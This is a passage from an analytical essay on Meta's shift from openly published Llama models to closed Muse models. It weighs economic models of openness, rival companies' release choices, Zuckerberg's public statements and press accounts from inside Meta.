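Share prices provide weak evidence of this change. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how investors reacted to two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Meta's shares rose 1.9% after the first release, while the Nasdaq 100 index fell 3.0%. After the second, Meta's shares fell 5.2% and the index fell 3.1%. We would expect this if investors had come to see Meta as a seller of AI as well as a user of it. But DeepSeek's release was mostly news about cheaper computing, which helps a company that buys a lot of it, while Kimi K3's release was not. Taboga also warns that companies reported earnings in both periods, and that a wider fall in chip stocks and the war between the US and Iran affected the second period.

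A company may also value openness for its own sake. If $P$ is the amount of profit it would give up for that, it publishes when

$$P > (L + H) - (I + S + R)$$

For the company that sells no access, the right-hand side is −$350 million. It would publish even if $P$ were zero, so publishing tells us nothing about its principles. If the company with $2 billion of sales published its best model, it would show that it valued openness at more than $250 million. If it doesn't publish, $P$ is probably below $250 million, but it could be $200 million or nothing at all. (Any real danger from the model would belong on the cost side and make $P$ harder still to infer.)

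By this reasoning, Meta's decision to close Muse Wonder implies a limit on how much it would give up for openness, but outsiders can't estimate that limit because they don't know the other terms in the calculation.

### Formal models of the choice

Economists have worked out versions of this trade-off in more detail. In Habibi's theoretical model, a technology company owns some share of all the products that could use a language model. It has a model of quality $q$ that is better than the best open alternative, and it must either publish it for good or keep it closed for another period and sell access. The quality next period, $q'$, is

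$$q' = q + \psi K_{\text{own}} + \phi K_{\text{others}} \quad \text{if open}, \qquad q' = q + \psi K_{\text{own}} \quad \text{if closed}$$

where $K$ is the computing power that the company and everyone else put into using the model, and $\psi$ and $\phi$ are how well that use turns into improvements. An open model improves faster, which makes the company's own products more profitable. A closed one earns money at once, but customers who won't pay use the open alternative and improve that instead.

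Habibi finds that the company publishes its model if its lead over the best open model is below some threshold, and keeps it closed if the lead is larger. Size matters too, and mid-sized companies have the most reason to publish. A small company has few products that would gain from a better model, so it prefers to sell access, while a very large one doesn't need much help from outsiders.

He also tested how a lead affects openness in 86 real models, measuring the lead by scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A model that scored ten points higher than the best open one was about 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. With the other factors held equal, models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to be open than models from other for-profit developers.

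A developer worried about safety and one seeking profit could both produce the pattern in these data. Once Habibi accounted for a model's lead, its absolute score made no measurable difference. That might seem to count against a safety explanation, since danger presumably depends on what a model can do, but a developer concerned with marginal risk would also look at the lead. The sample is also dated, containing only models from before 2025.

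Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result through different reasoning in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their analysis, a developer that opens its model gains reputation and passes the cost of running the model to users, but gives up its share of the revenue that other firms earn with it. Without regulation, the developer generally prefers to close the model as performance rises, even if the gain in reputation is fairly large. It partly opens a weak model so that others will adopt and improve it.

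In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a developer can open its model and still charge for it. Customers learn how to work with the model as they build products on it. Openness here covers documentation, tools and rights as well as weights. If customers learn little that is specific to the model, the developer opens it fully, charges a high fee and accepts that they will later leave. If they learn somewhat more, the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. If they learn a great deal, their experience keeps them loyal, and the developer can lower the fee and open up again to some extent.

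So a developer's openness could fall and then partly recover without any change in its values. Meta's openness followed that pattern, and Xu and colleagues mention the closed launch of Muse Spark as an example of why openness deserves study. But in their model, how much customers learn causes the change in openness, and they don't show that this changed for Meta. All three models also assume a self-interested developer, so they can be used to predict what such a company would do but can't be evidence that Meta is one.

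### OpenAI, Google and Nvidia

The business reading implies that companies publish models when they don't sell them or are behind competitors. OpenAI's history fits this fairly well. It released GPT-2 openly but kept GPT-3 closed and sold access to it. Habibi describes GPT-3 as far ahead of the open models of its day. In 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave a different reason for staying closed. He called the company's earlier openness "wrong" and predicted that everyone would soon see that open-sourcing AI was unwise, according to Fortune (2023).

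OpenAI published weights again in August 2025, releasing the gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence while keeping its flagship models closed. Taboga describes such releases by American laboratories as partly a response to DeepSeek. That makes sense commercially, since OpenAI could win over developers who were going to use an open model anyway. Its earlier safety concern may still have been sincere, because strong open models from other companies were already available by then.

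Google is the most useful comparison with Meta. It too earns most of its money from advertising, yet it has kept its Gemini models closed and published only a family of smaller models, called Gemma. The number of products that could use a language model doesn't easily explain the difference. As a rough measure of that number, Habibi looked at patent applications on text generation and counted the technology categories they covered. Meta's applications covered 11% of the categories and Google's covered 13%.

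Google, however, had a cloud business through which it could sell Gemini to other companies, and Meta had nothing comparable in the Llama years. This difference supports the business reading, and in particular the importance of $L$. It also means that Meta's advertising business alone does not explain Llama.

Nvidia sells chips, which are a complement to every model. It also publishes models, such as the Nemotron family, and anyone who runs them needs hardware. Closed models need chips too, but they concentrate the buying in a few large companies that can bargain hard or design their own chips, so Nvidia has reason to want many smaller customers. Open models can also hurt Nvidia. Its shares fell 17% when DeepSeek R1 seemed to show that good models needed far fewer chips. That fear turned out to be exaggerated, at least over the next eighteen months. Taboga reports that people used both open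 and closed models more, and demand for AI chips didn't decline.

### The July 2026 letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), on 24 July 2026. Tom's Hardware noted that it came four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. The signers asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared data and tools. They also made the anti-concentration argument, warning against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers".

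Most of the first signers would benefit if models were cheap. Nvidia sells chips, Dell sells servers, Microsoft rents out computing power, IBM and ServiceNow sell business software, and Hugging Face hosts open models. Meta also signed, three and a half months after launching Muse Spark without releasing its weights. The signers also defended distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), which is most useful to developers whose models lag behind.

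OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* suggested a commercial reason: they led in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Likewise, in Habibi's model, a company gains from a stronger open-source community when its lead is small but from a weaker one when its lead is large, so a company far ahead has a motive to lobby against open source.

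This explanation soon became harder to defend, because OpenAI and Google signed, along with Amazon and SpaceX, which also develops AI models. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had passed 270 names by 3 August. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told journalists the day before the letter appeared that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and Apple didn't sign. Apple's absence is odd under the complement theory, because a good free model makes an expensive Mac more useful. But companies decline to sign letters for many reasons, and Anthropic could have stayed away out of commercial interest or concern about dangerous models.

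Signing the letter also doesn't commit a company to publish a model, so OpenAI could sign it and keep its flagship closed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an argument aimed at a government that might restrict open weights. A company can want the freedom to release open weights, for others or as an option for later, without intending to release its best work that way. Meta's signature is therefore weaker evidence of its motive than its decision to publish Muse Glimmer 17 days later.

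### Companies that publish what they sell

The choices of two Chinese companies are harder to explain. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, according to a count that Xu and colleagues cite. Alibaba may lose some customers to other companies that host Qwen, but it also sells computing power and has a large shopping business, so it resembles the companies in Spolsky's essay.

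Moonshot AI, by contrast, depends on selling access to its models, yet in July 2026 it presented Kimi K3 as an open model with weights to follow. It charged close to what the leading closed models charge, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Company | Weights it publishes | What it sells | Does it publish what it sells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Access to its closed flagship models | No |
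| Google | Gemma | Advertising, cloud services, access to Gemini | Mostly no |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Chips | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Online shopping, cloud services, hosting of Qwen | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Access to Kimi K3 | Yes |

Moonshot's choice may be less costly than it looks. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would need six of the 512-gigabyte machines discussed earlier, so most customers will pay someone to run it. Moonshot had so many customers that it briefly stopped taking new subscriptions for lack of capacity. When a model is hard to run, giving away its weights loses the developer less revenue. This should make us more sceptical of the claim that Meta had to close its best models once it had something to sell.

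But Moonshot's position is risky. When it released Kimi K3, the shares of two other Chinese laboratories that publish their models, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent lost less than 2%, and Xiaomi gained. Taboga explains that the bigger companies have other businesses that can make money from AI. The same warnings about other news that week apply here. Meta is much more like Alibaba than Zhipu, and could survive giving away a product that it also sells.

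The other half of the prediction, that companies publish when they trail, is hard to disprove. Only one or two companies lead at any time, so nearly every open release comes from a company that trails. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index when it came out, so it only just counts as trailing. A clear counterexample would be a company that published the best model in the world while selling access to it. None of these companies has done so, but a developer worried about danger would also avoid it.

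Three or five companies are a small sample for a test like this. If each company had a 50% chance of fitting the prediction by luck, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia would all fit one time in eight. If the prediction were loose enough to raise that chance to 80%, all three would fit about half the time. The evidence is weaker still because the companies' choices aren't independent. They all reacted to DeepSeek, competed for the same developers and watched the same debate in Washington.

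Companies don't always follow their interests. Spolsky concedes that Sun Microsystems gave away software to sell hardware while also promoting Java, which made its hardware easier to replace, and he blames Sun's hatred of Microsoft. He also admits that Netscape's managers may have gone along with what their programmers wanted, and that the result happened to suit the company. Something similar could have happened at Meta, where researchers who believed in openness may have been able to pursue it because, for a few years, the company had no financial reason to object.

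Another problem is that the sale of access may not explain why Meta closed Muse Spark, since selling was also Meta's choice. Meta may have closed the model to earn money from it, or closed it for another reason and then charged for access because that was the obvious thing to do with a closed model. Comparisons with other companies can't show which happened, since we see both decisions only after they have been made.

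## What Zuckerberg and Meta said, 2023 to 2026

On the Dwarkesh Podcast on 18 April 2024, Zuckerberg described two circumstances in which Meta might stop publishing its models. This was about two years before Meta launched Muse Spark, its closed flagship.

Danger was one reason Zuckerberg gave for not releasing a model. He said he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta built, and that Meta would hold a model back if "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" made publishing it irresponsible. When Patel asked what sort of change would make him hesitate over the next Llama, Zuckerberg said it was hard to answer in the abstract. He said any product can behave badly, so he cared less about which bad behaviours a model showed than about whether Meta could mitigate them.

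The other was money. Patel asked whether Meta would still publish a model that was totally safe but had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He thought publishing it could help a lot, since Meta would save billions if outsiders found a way to run models 10% more cheaply. But he said that Meta publishes infrastructure, such as its server designs, and doesn't tend to publish products, such as the code for Instagram. The decision would be harder if the model became "more of the product itself", he said, because Meta would be commoditizing itself by giving it away. He didn't think AI had reached that point.

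Two and a half years later, Meta was charging for Muse Wonder by the token. The table lists the main statements on release policy from the whole period, starting with the remark about revenue that Habibi quotes.

| Date | Statement and audience | Reasons given | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Remark on revenue from Llama | Little revenue expected soon, perhaps some in the long term | |
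| 18 April 2024 | Dwarkesh Podcast, to listeners interested in technology | For openness: outside improvements, lower costs, no gatekeepers, no institution with far stronger AI than the rest | Only while it helps Meta, and not after a dangerous "qualitative change" |
| 23 July 2024 | Letter with Llama 3.1, to developers and policymakers | For openness: independence from rivals' platforms, spread of power, security, American competitiveness | Safety depends on everyone having "similar generations" of models |
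| Spring 2025 | Dwarkesh Podcast again | For openness: rivals might stop publishing if Meta did | The largest companies must talk to Meta before using Llama |
| 30 July 2025 | Letter on personal superintelligence, to the public | Against opening everything: "novel safety concerns" | Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" |
| 30 July 2025 | Earnings call, to investors | Against opening everything: model size, help to competitors, safety | Meta expects to keep sharing "leading open source models" |
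| 28 July 2026 | Wall Street Journal op-ed, to the public and policymakers | For wide access: concentrated power is dangerous | |
| 10 August 2026 | Long essay, to the public and policymakers | For openness: it prevents centralization and helps America lead | "Some" open models, under safety criteria that the board approves |
| 12 October 2026 | Newspaper interview at the launch of Muse Wonder | None for keeping the model closed | Meta sells the best versions to businesses |
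| 15 October 2026 | Posts on X about Muse Spark Open, to developers | For this model: its rank among American open models, and how well it runs on Apple computers | |

### Two exceptions, both from 2024

Zuckerberg's safety exception predates Meta's price list. In April 2024 Meta wanted a share of the revenue when big cloud companies resold Llama, but Zuckerberg said this wasn't the main thing it was doing. So he can't have invented the safety exception in 2025 to cover a commercial decision, which helps Meta's case. But the commercial exception is just as old, and it fits Muse Wonder much more clearly, because whether the model is dangerously capable is debatable and nobody disputes that it is a product.

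The safety exception was also very loosely defined. Patel said he wished Meta would write down in advance which capabilities would rule out publishing a model, as other laboratories had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk but wanted to focus on more ordinary harms, such as fraud and violence. With no threshold on record, he could invoke the exception for almost any strong model or for none, and outsiders can't check whether Muse Wonder exceeded the limit he had in mind in 2024.

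He was much firmer in his July 2024 letter, where he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", as quoted by Nolan. That claim is hard to reconcile with making open source depend on whether it helps Meta.

The politics of that summer may explain the difference. Time called the letter "a deft political move". Bills in California and Washington would have limited what companies like Meta could publish, and many of the investors and executives who praised the letter were campaigning against such rules. Someone arguing that the law shouldn't restrict open models has little reason to dwell on when he would restrict them himself. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), sceptics thought Meta had embraced openness because it came late to AI and wanted to make the field more competitive.

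Zuckerberg told Patel that many of Meta's investors were sceptical too. They couldn't understand why Meta would open-source its models, and assumed that openness was a temporary phase before it made them proprietary. He compared their view to that of Romans before Augustus, who thought of peace as a short rest before the next attack. The investors' assumption now looks fairly shrewd, but Zuckerberg's comparison is some evidence that he hadn't always planned to close Meta's models, unless he was bluffing.

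A year later, back on the Dwarkesh Podcast in spring 2025, Zuckerberg doubted that other companies would stay open. He said it was unclear whether they were "dabbling" or whether openness was fundamental for them, as he said it was for Meta. He gave the example of Android, Google's phone software, which started open and gradually became more closed. He thought rivals might be publishing models only because Meta did, since their "revealed preference" had been for closed ones.

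In the same interview, he said Meta would want a free assistant, probably supported by ads, and a premium service for people who wanted more computing power. He did not say that the model behind it would be closed. But he already expected to charge for AI a few months before he publicly urged caution about open source, so the 2025 letter is much weaker evidence that safety came first than the 2024 podcast is.

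### One day, two audiences

That letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, has only a short passage on release policy. Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should reach the world as broadly as possible, but that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The only reason he gave for this care was that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

On Meta's earnings call the same day, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as he pursued superintelligence and greater returns on Meta's infrastructure (transcript, Meta, 2025). Zuckerberg said he didn't think it had "particularly changed". He said Meta had always published some of its models but not others, and he expected this to continue. He then said that some models were getting too big for many outsiders to use, which made him wonder whether publishing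 them was "really just primarily helping competitors". He mentioned safety only after that, referring back to the letter.

So investors heard two reasons that the letter left out. Anmuth had asked about returns, and a short letter can't cover everything, but anyone who read only the letter would have thought that danger was the only reason.

Outsiders saw a change coming despite what Zuckerberg told Anmuth. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) said Meta might now play down open source as a tool for individual empowerment. A columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the change "a critical pivot" and thought the day's announcements had helped Meta through what could have looked like an embarrassing admission that its first approach was misguided.

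Neither of the extra reasons is very convincing. Size may have been a real worry in 2025, but it didn't stop Meta from publishing Muse Spark Open in 2026, with about twice the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3 model.

Helping competitors is a stranger objection for Zuckerberg to raise. If Meta publishes weights so that no company gets too far ahead, it should want to help competitors. He may have meant that closed rivals would use Meta's advances and publish nothing in return, which could widen the leaders' advantage. But he didn't say that, and to investors the remark would have sounded like ordinary commercial caution.

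Zuckerberg has been quite open about the business case for publishing models, and not only with investors. He described his frustration with Apple in the 2024 letter, and in Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he again traced Meta's belief in open platforms partly to the restrictions on mobile developers. But he left the business case for closing models out of his public letter in July 2025.

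The audience seems to have mattered in 2026 as well. Zuckerberg wrote the August essay while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese open models, and he addressed much of it to policymakers. He warned them against any policy that delays American models by even a month, opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked for looser rules on training data. He had previewed the argument in the July op-ed, where he wrote that the case for extreme concentration "seems dangerous", according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is 'Dangerous'*. In the essay, the same sentence ends with "seems inherently problematic".

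When launching products, Zuckerberg talked about other things. In September, in Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, he said he wanted to give "every person in the world" a capable agent, which Meta can do without publishing any weights. In October he often talked about the cost of catching up. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg reveals uncertainty behind Meta's $200 billion AI push* reports his account of asking Wang whether a cheque for $100 billion or $200 billion was sure to pay off. When Meta published Muse Spark Open, Wang called it the most capable American open-weight model and Zuckerberg said it ran "great" on Apple's new desktops, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

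Zuckerberg made his most prominent public cases against concentrated power in July 2024 and the summer of 2026, when governments were considering limits on open models. That timing looks calculated, but he had also made the argument to Patel in April 2024, in an exchange I find hard to read as lobbying. The question was about bioweapons, and he had no obvious need to bring up concentrated power. Patel had objected that anyone could remove a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Zuckerberg conceded the point and replied that he stayed up at night worrying more about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everyone else.

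### Keeping powerful models to themselves

In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg said the most dangerous scenario was leading laboratories training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves", even if they "rationalize" this on safety grounds. A year earlier, he had given safety as his reason for not publishing everything.

These positions are compatible if we read them literally. In 2025 Zuckerberg was cautious about publishing weights, and in 2026 he objected to purely internal use of models. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, so it isn't doing what he warned against.

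But he gave the warning because he feared a system that no other system can check, and that fear applies partly to Meta too, since Meta can cut off its customers. He also told readers to distrust safety as an excuse for keeping a model internal. A company that keeps the weights and charges for access can make a similar excuse. It deserves some of the same distrust, but less, because outsiders can at least test a model they can pay to use.

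Zuckerberg sounded less worried as Meta's models got stronger. In July 2025 he wrote of novel safety concerns. In August 2026 he told Axios that centralization worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about". By October he believed developers could build AI responsibly with "normal guardrails", and he wouldn't give a probability of catastrophe, according to a Financial Times interview carried by The Irish Times, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI 'frontier'* (2026). If fear of misuse had led Meta to close its best model, we would expect him to have sounded more worried by then.

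Zuckerberg could coherently argue that Muse Wonder is safe behind an API but unsafe as a download, because guardrails work only while somebody controls the model. But Meta published Muse Spark Open with "strong safeguards" that people can strip out, so the argument works only if Muse Wonder is the more dangerous of the two. In the October interview, Zuckerberg said that Meta had sometimes slowed its internal work to keep its products safe, but he didn't name anything Muse Wonder can do that would make its weights too dangerous to publish.

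The essay also gives a different explanation for the gap in open releases. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that Meta Superintelligence Labs was up and running. This suggests that the new team needed time, which could explain why Muse Spark was closed in April 2026, but not why Meta closed Muse Wonder six months later, when the team was publishing weights again. Bloomberg's Griffin and Wagner were blunter, writing in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that over the past year Meta had started to prioritise models it could keep proprietary and charge for.

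The word "resume" also fits poorly with the July 2025 earnings call, when Zuckerberg told investors to expect Meta to continue sharing leading open models and to remain a leader in open source. A year later, he promised to start releasing "some" open models again. Axios had reported that plan in April, so it predated the essay. But investors who believed his 2025 answer would have expected Meta to stay closer to its openness of the Llama years than it did.

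### How far to believe him

Public statements are good evidence of what Zuckerberg promised and when, and we can compare those promises with what Meta did. They are much poorer evidence of his motives, because someone who closed a model for profit and wanted to look responsible would say that safety required it, just as someone who closed it out of fear would.

The most useful statements are those the speaker had some reason not to make. The best example is "As long as it's helping us", which Zuckerberg would not have said if he only wanted to look principled. The remark about helping competitors was just as frank, but we learn less from it because investors would have been glad to hear it.

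A charitable reader could reasonably argue that Zuckerberg has been consistent. He declined to promise that Meta would publish everything in 2024 and again in 2025. He expressed his fear of one institution having overwhelming AI in both the podcast and the 2026 essay. He had doubted that rivals would keep publishing without Meta, but OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories published strong models between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, so by 2026 the world depended less on Meta's weights. He also promised in August to open a version of Muse Spark, and Meta did so. The July 2024 letter is harder to reconcile with this account, because in it he made openness sound like much more than a policy to review with each release.

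The least charitable reading is that Zuckerberg has said whatever suited Meta at the time. He said openness was necessary when Meta had little to sell and lawmakers were considering limits, then said Meta had to be careful when it began spending heavily on a new laboratory. The Week's *Meta* quotes the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who wrote in August 2026 that Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had "failed to build a competitive one". Two months later, Meta launched a model that it considered competitive with the best, and kept it closed. Lee seems to have predicted this correctly, but Meta had also kept Muse Spark closed although it lagged behind its rivals, so being behind wasn't enough to make Meta publish a model.

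Zuckerberg's own standards for judging rivals also count against Meta. In the 2024 letter, as Time reports, he suggested that closed companies might warn about open models because they made their money from selling access. Meta now sells access too, so its own caution deserves the same skepticism. In 2025 he wanted to judge rivals by their revealed preference, or what they did before open competitors put pressure on them. That test doesn't quite fit Meta, which faced plenty of open competition in 2026. But once Meta had a model it could sell as a frontier product, it chose not to publish it.

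I think the podcast is the best guide to what Zuckerberg believed. He seems to have thought that openness was good for both the world and Meta, and when asked, he said that his support for it depended on the benefit to Meta. He mostly left that condition out when he wrote for the public. This is less cynical than planning all along to close the models, but it makes the principle much weaker than the 2024 letter implied.

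## Accounts from inside Meta: press reports, former staff and court records

Zuckerberg's public remarks don't show which arguments influenced him and his executives when they decided what to release. Several people who took part in the 2023 decision to publish Llama 2 have described it under their own names. We know much less about the turn to closed models in 2025, because nearly all the accounts are anonymous and the most outspoken named witness had little to do with Meta's language models by then.

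### The 2023 decision

Meta first released Llama only to researchers who applied for access, and it barred commercial use. The company was wary because it had recently released Galactica, an open model trained on scientific texts, and shut it down after three days of outrage over invented research papers and worse output. But the first Llama model leaked within weeks. Developers liked it so much that they wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives asking for a proper release, and Meta's leaders argued on weekly calls about whether to publish the next version.

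Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, tells this story through accounts from several people involved. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who ran Fundamental AI Research, wanted a wide release. They thought it would improve the model faster and at lower cost, helping Meta catch up with its rivals. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something customers were used to getting for free, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used the model for hacking. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of generative AI, remembers Zuckerberg consulting people on every side. LeCun says Zuckerberg then made the decision himself, saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

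LeCun has since told the story again at a conference, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he named Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, as his main ally. In both versions, Zuckerberg made the decision.

These witnesses still worked at Meta in 2024 and had good reason to present the decision well. Zuckerberg had published his letter about spreading power four months before Goldman's article, so they could easily have said that this concern guided the company in 2023. The reasons Goldman attributes to them are speed, cost and catching up. She may have left out others, but those she reports are closer to a business case than to the letter's argument about spreading power.

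The power argument in her article comes from an outsider, Patrick Wendell, a cofounder of the data company Databricks, which offered Llama to its customers. Wendell guessed that Zuckerberg didn't want one or two companies to control all access to AI, as Apple and Google had dominated mobile computing. That worry is also partly about Meta's own dependence on rivals.

LeCun also claims an earlier influence. According to Windows Central, he agreed to build Meta's language model only on condition that it would be open source and free. That would support the idea that researchers who believed in openness got their way as long as openness did the company little harm. But the first Llama required an application and had no commercial licence, so either the condition was looser than LeCun remembers or Meta set it aside after Galactica.

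### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Llama 4 had a poor reception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) listed complaints that Meta had rushed it, revealed too little about it and possibly inflated its scores. LeCun confirmed part of this when he left the company. He told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved (summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

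LeCun says he had done almost nothing on Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he was at best a close observer of these events. But unnamed sources in CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) support his main point. They called the failure of Llama 4 a significant catalyst for Zuckerberg's change of course, and said that the chief product officer, Chris Cox, lost control of the AI division because of it.

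A bad open model isn't an obvious reason to switch to a closed one. LeCun blamed pressure to move too fast and product teams that chose safe, proven ideas, and neither problem comes from publishing weights. In Habibi's model, a company that falls behind has more reason to publish. But Llama 4 did weaken the case LeCun and Pineau had made in 2023 that outside use would make Llama improve faster. After two years of such use, Llama had still fallen behind. If Meta's leaders concluded that outside improvements were worth less than they had hoped, they had less reason to stay open even before they had anything to sell.

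Meta had also trained a more powerful open model, Behemoth, but kept delaying its release. Engineers doubted that it improved enough on earlier models, according to May 2025 reports cited by Mezha. Sources told The New York Times that Meta stopped testing it once the new laboratory started work, according to TechCrunch's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Behemoth therefore had problems before anyone reportedly proposed a closed replacement, and Meta could have dropped it without changing its mind about openness.

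In July 2025, a small group of the new laboratory's leaders, including Alexandr Wang, discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The Times reported the discussion the following week, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, and Siegler quotes that report in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*. Zuckerberg had not yet approved any change.

Meta's spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was "unchanged", that it would continue to release leading open models, and that it expected to train "a mix of open and closed models". The spokesperson didn't deny that the discussion had taken place. They also didn't say which models would be closed, so Meta could close its flagship without contradicting the statement. Siegler called the reply gaslighting and predicted that Meta would keep its most advanced models closed while publishing older and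 smaller ones. His prediction, which he based only on what competitors did, was mostly right.

### Why Avocado might be closed

In December 2025, two news organisations reported on a model code-named Avocado that Wang's group, TBD Lab, was developing. Both cited unnamed sources who thought the model might be closed, and between them the sources gave two reasons.

The plainer motive was money. *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025) cites people familiar with the plans who said Meta could sell access to a closed model and called Wang an advocate of closed models. CNBC had already reported in July that leaders and expensive new hires at the laboratory questioned the open strategy and preferred to build a more powerful proprietary model.

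The other reason was DeepSeek. CNBC's sources said some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek's R1 had incorporated parts of Llama's architecture. An architecture is a model's design, not its weights, but DeepSeek also released smaller versions of R1 built on Llama and Qwen (The Next Web, 2026). Zuckerberg may have had this in mind when he told investors in July 2025 that publishing very large models might mostly help competitors.

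Like that remark, anger about R1 is hard to reconcile with the anti-concentration argument, because Llama had helped a smaller rival catch up with the leaders. Someone who wanted AI spread among American companies, or among democracies, could still object to helping a Chinese laboratory, and Zuckerberg has often said he wants America to lead. But CNBC's sources described a lesson about the risks of open source, and their account does not limit the complaint to China.

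The resentment also didn't stop Meta from publishing Llama 4 three months after R1 came out. It probably became a stronger argument for closed models once Llama 4 failed.

Meanwhile, Wagner and Griffin's sources said, TBD Lab was training Avocado by distilling from other companies' open models: Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. If they were right, Meta was using its rivals' published weights while considering whether to withhold its own. That is ordinary business behaviour, but it would be awkward for a company that objected on principle to others using open models without releasing any.

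These accounts may be unreliable because few people had direct knowledge of TBD Lab's work. CNBC reported that the lab's members weren't on Workplace, Meta's internal social network, and that the group operated like a separate startup. Long-serving staff also had reason to describe the new strategy unkindly, given the friction between them and the newcomers. Both reports said only that Avocado "could" or "may" be closed. In a December statement to CNBC, Meta denied any meaningful change in the timing of its training and didn't address openness.

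### The plan for open versions

On 6 April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to eventually publish open versions of its new models. Two days later, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its open-source strategy. The sources for the Axios story sounded friendly to Wang, and its timing softened the bad news for developers. But the sources were right about the open versions, which began to appear that August.

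They also gave the fullest account of what the new leadership wanted. Wang thought OpenAI and Anthropic were turning towards governments and large businesses, whereas Meta could offer AI to consumers around the world and give developers an American model they could modify. He had indicated that some of the largest models would stay proprietary. Meta also argued that building AI into its free apps let it reach more people than its rivals did.

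This makes Wang look more favourable to open models than the "advocate of closed models" in the December report. Both descriptions can be true if he wanted to close the best models and publish others, as Meta later did. The sources may also have emphasised the part that suited them.

Axios's sources also said that before publishing anything, Meta wanted to make sure the open versions didn't add new levels of safety risk. That gives some support to the safety explanation, which the December sources didn't give as a reason. But Axios's sources were describing a check on the models Meta would publish, and they didn't say that safety risk was why the largest ones would stay closed. Axios's own interpretation was that Meta wanted to keep a competitive edge.

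### LeCun's proposal, and what he has to gain

LeCun told a United Nations open-source conference in 2026 that it would be very dangerous for democracy if proprietary systems from a handful of companies supplied everyone's information. He also described something he had wanted Meta to do. Belshaw (2026) transcribes the speech in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

He proposed that countries, universities and companies train one model together. Each would train a copy on its own data and computers, then send the others only the updated weights, not the data. Repeating this many times would produce a shared model that had learned from everyone's data. Anyone could then adapt it. This would spread power further than publishing Llama did, because outsiders would help build the model as well as use it.

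LeCun said he had tried to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important role, "but that didn't quite fly". He didn't say why. Meta's leaders may have doubted that the method could produce a competitive model, which nobody had shown, or they may not have wanted to share control. The refusal shows that Meta turned down a more ambitious plan, but it is only weak evidence that the company cared little about spreading power.

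LeCun has interests of his own. He now helps run this project, Tapestry, outside Meta. His new company has raised $1.03 billion to pursue its view that large language models are the wrong route to real intelligence, according to Oreskovic (2026). He therefore benefits if people think Meta's new laboratory is on the wrong track. He also resented having Wang as his boss. But The Decoder reported that he announced Meta would be a partner of the new company, which gives him some reason to soften his criticism of Meta.

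LeCun's departure is not clear evidence of a protest over openness. CNBC's sources said that layoffs in October 2025 played a key role, and his complaints were largely about research freedom and the focus on language models. Pineau's departure is even weaker evidence. The Associated Press' *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025) reported on 2 April that she was stepping down, months before the first reports that Meta might close its next model.

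### The Kadrey exhibits

Private messages would be better evidence than interviews, since their writers didn't expect the public to read them. A court unsealed some in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit over Meta's training of Llama on books from "shadow libraries", which offer copyrighted works for free. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) summarises the case.

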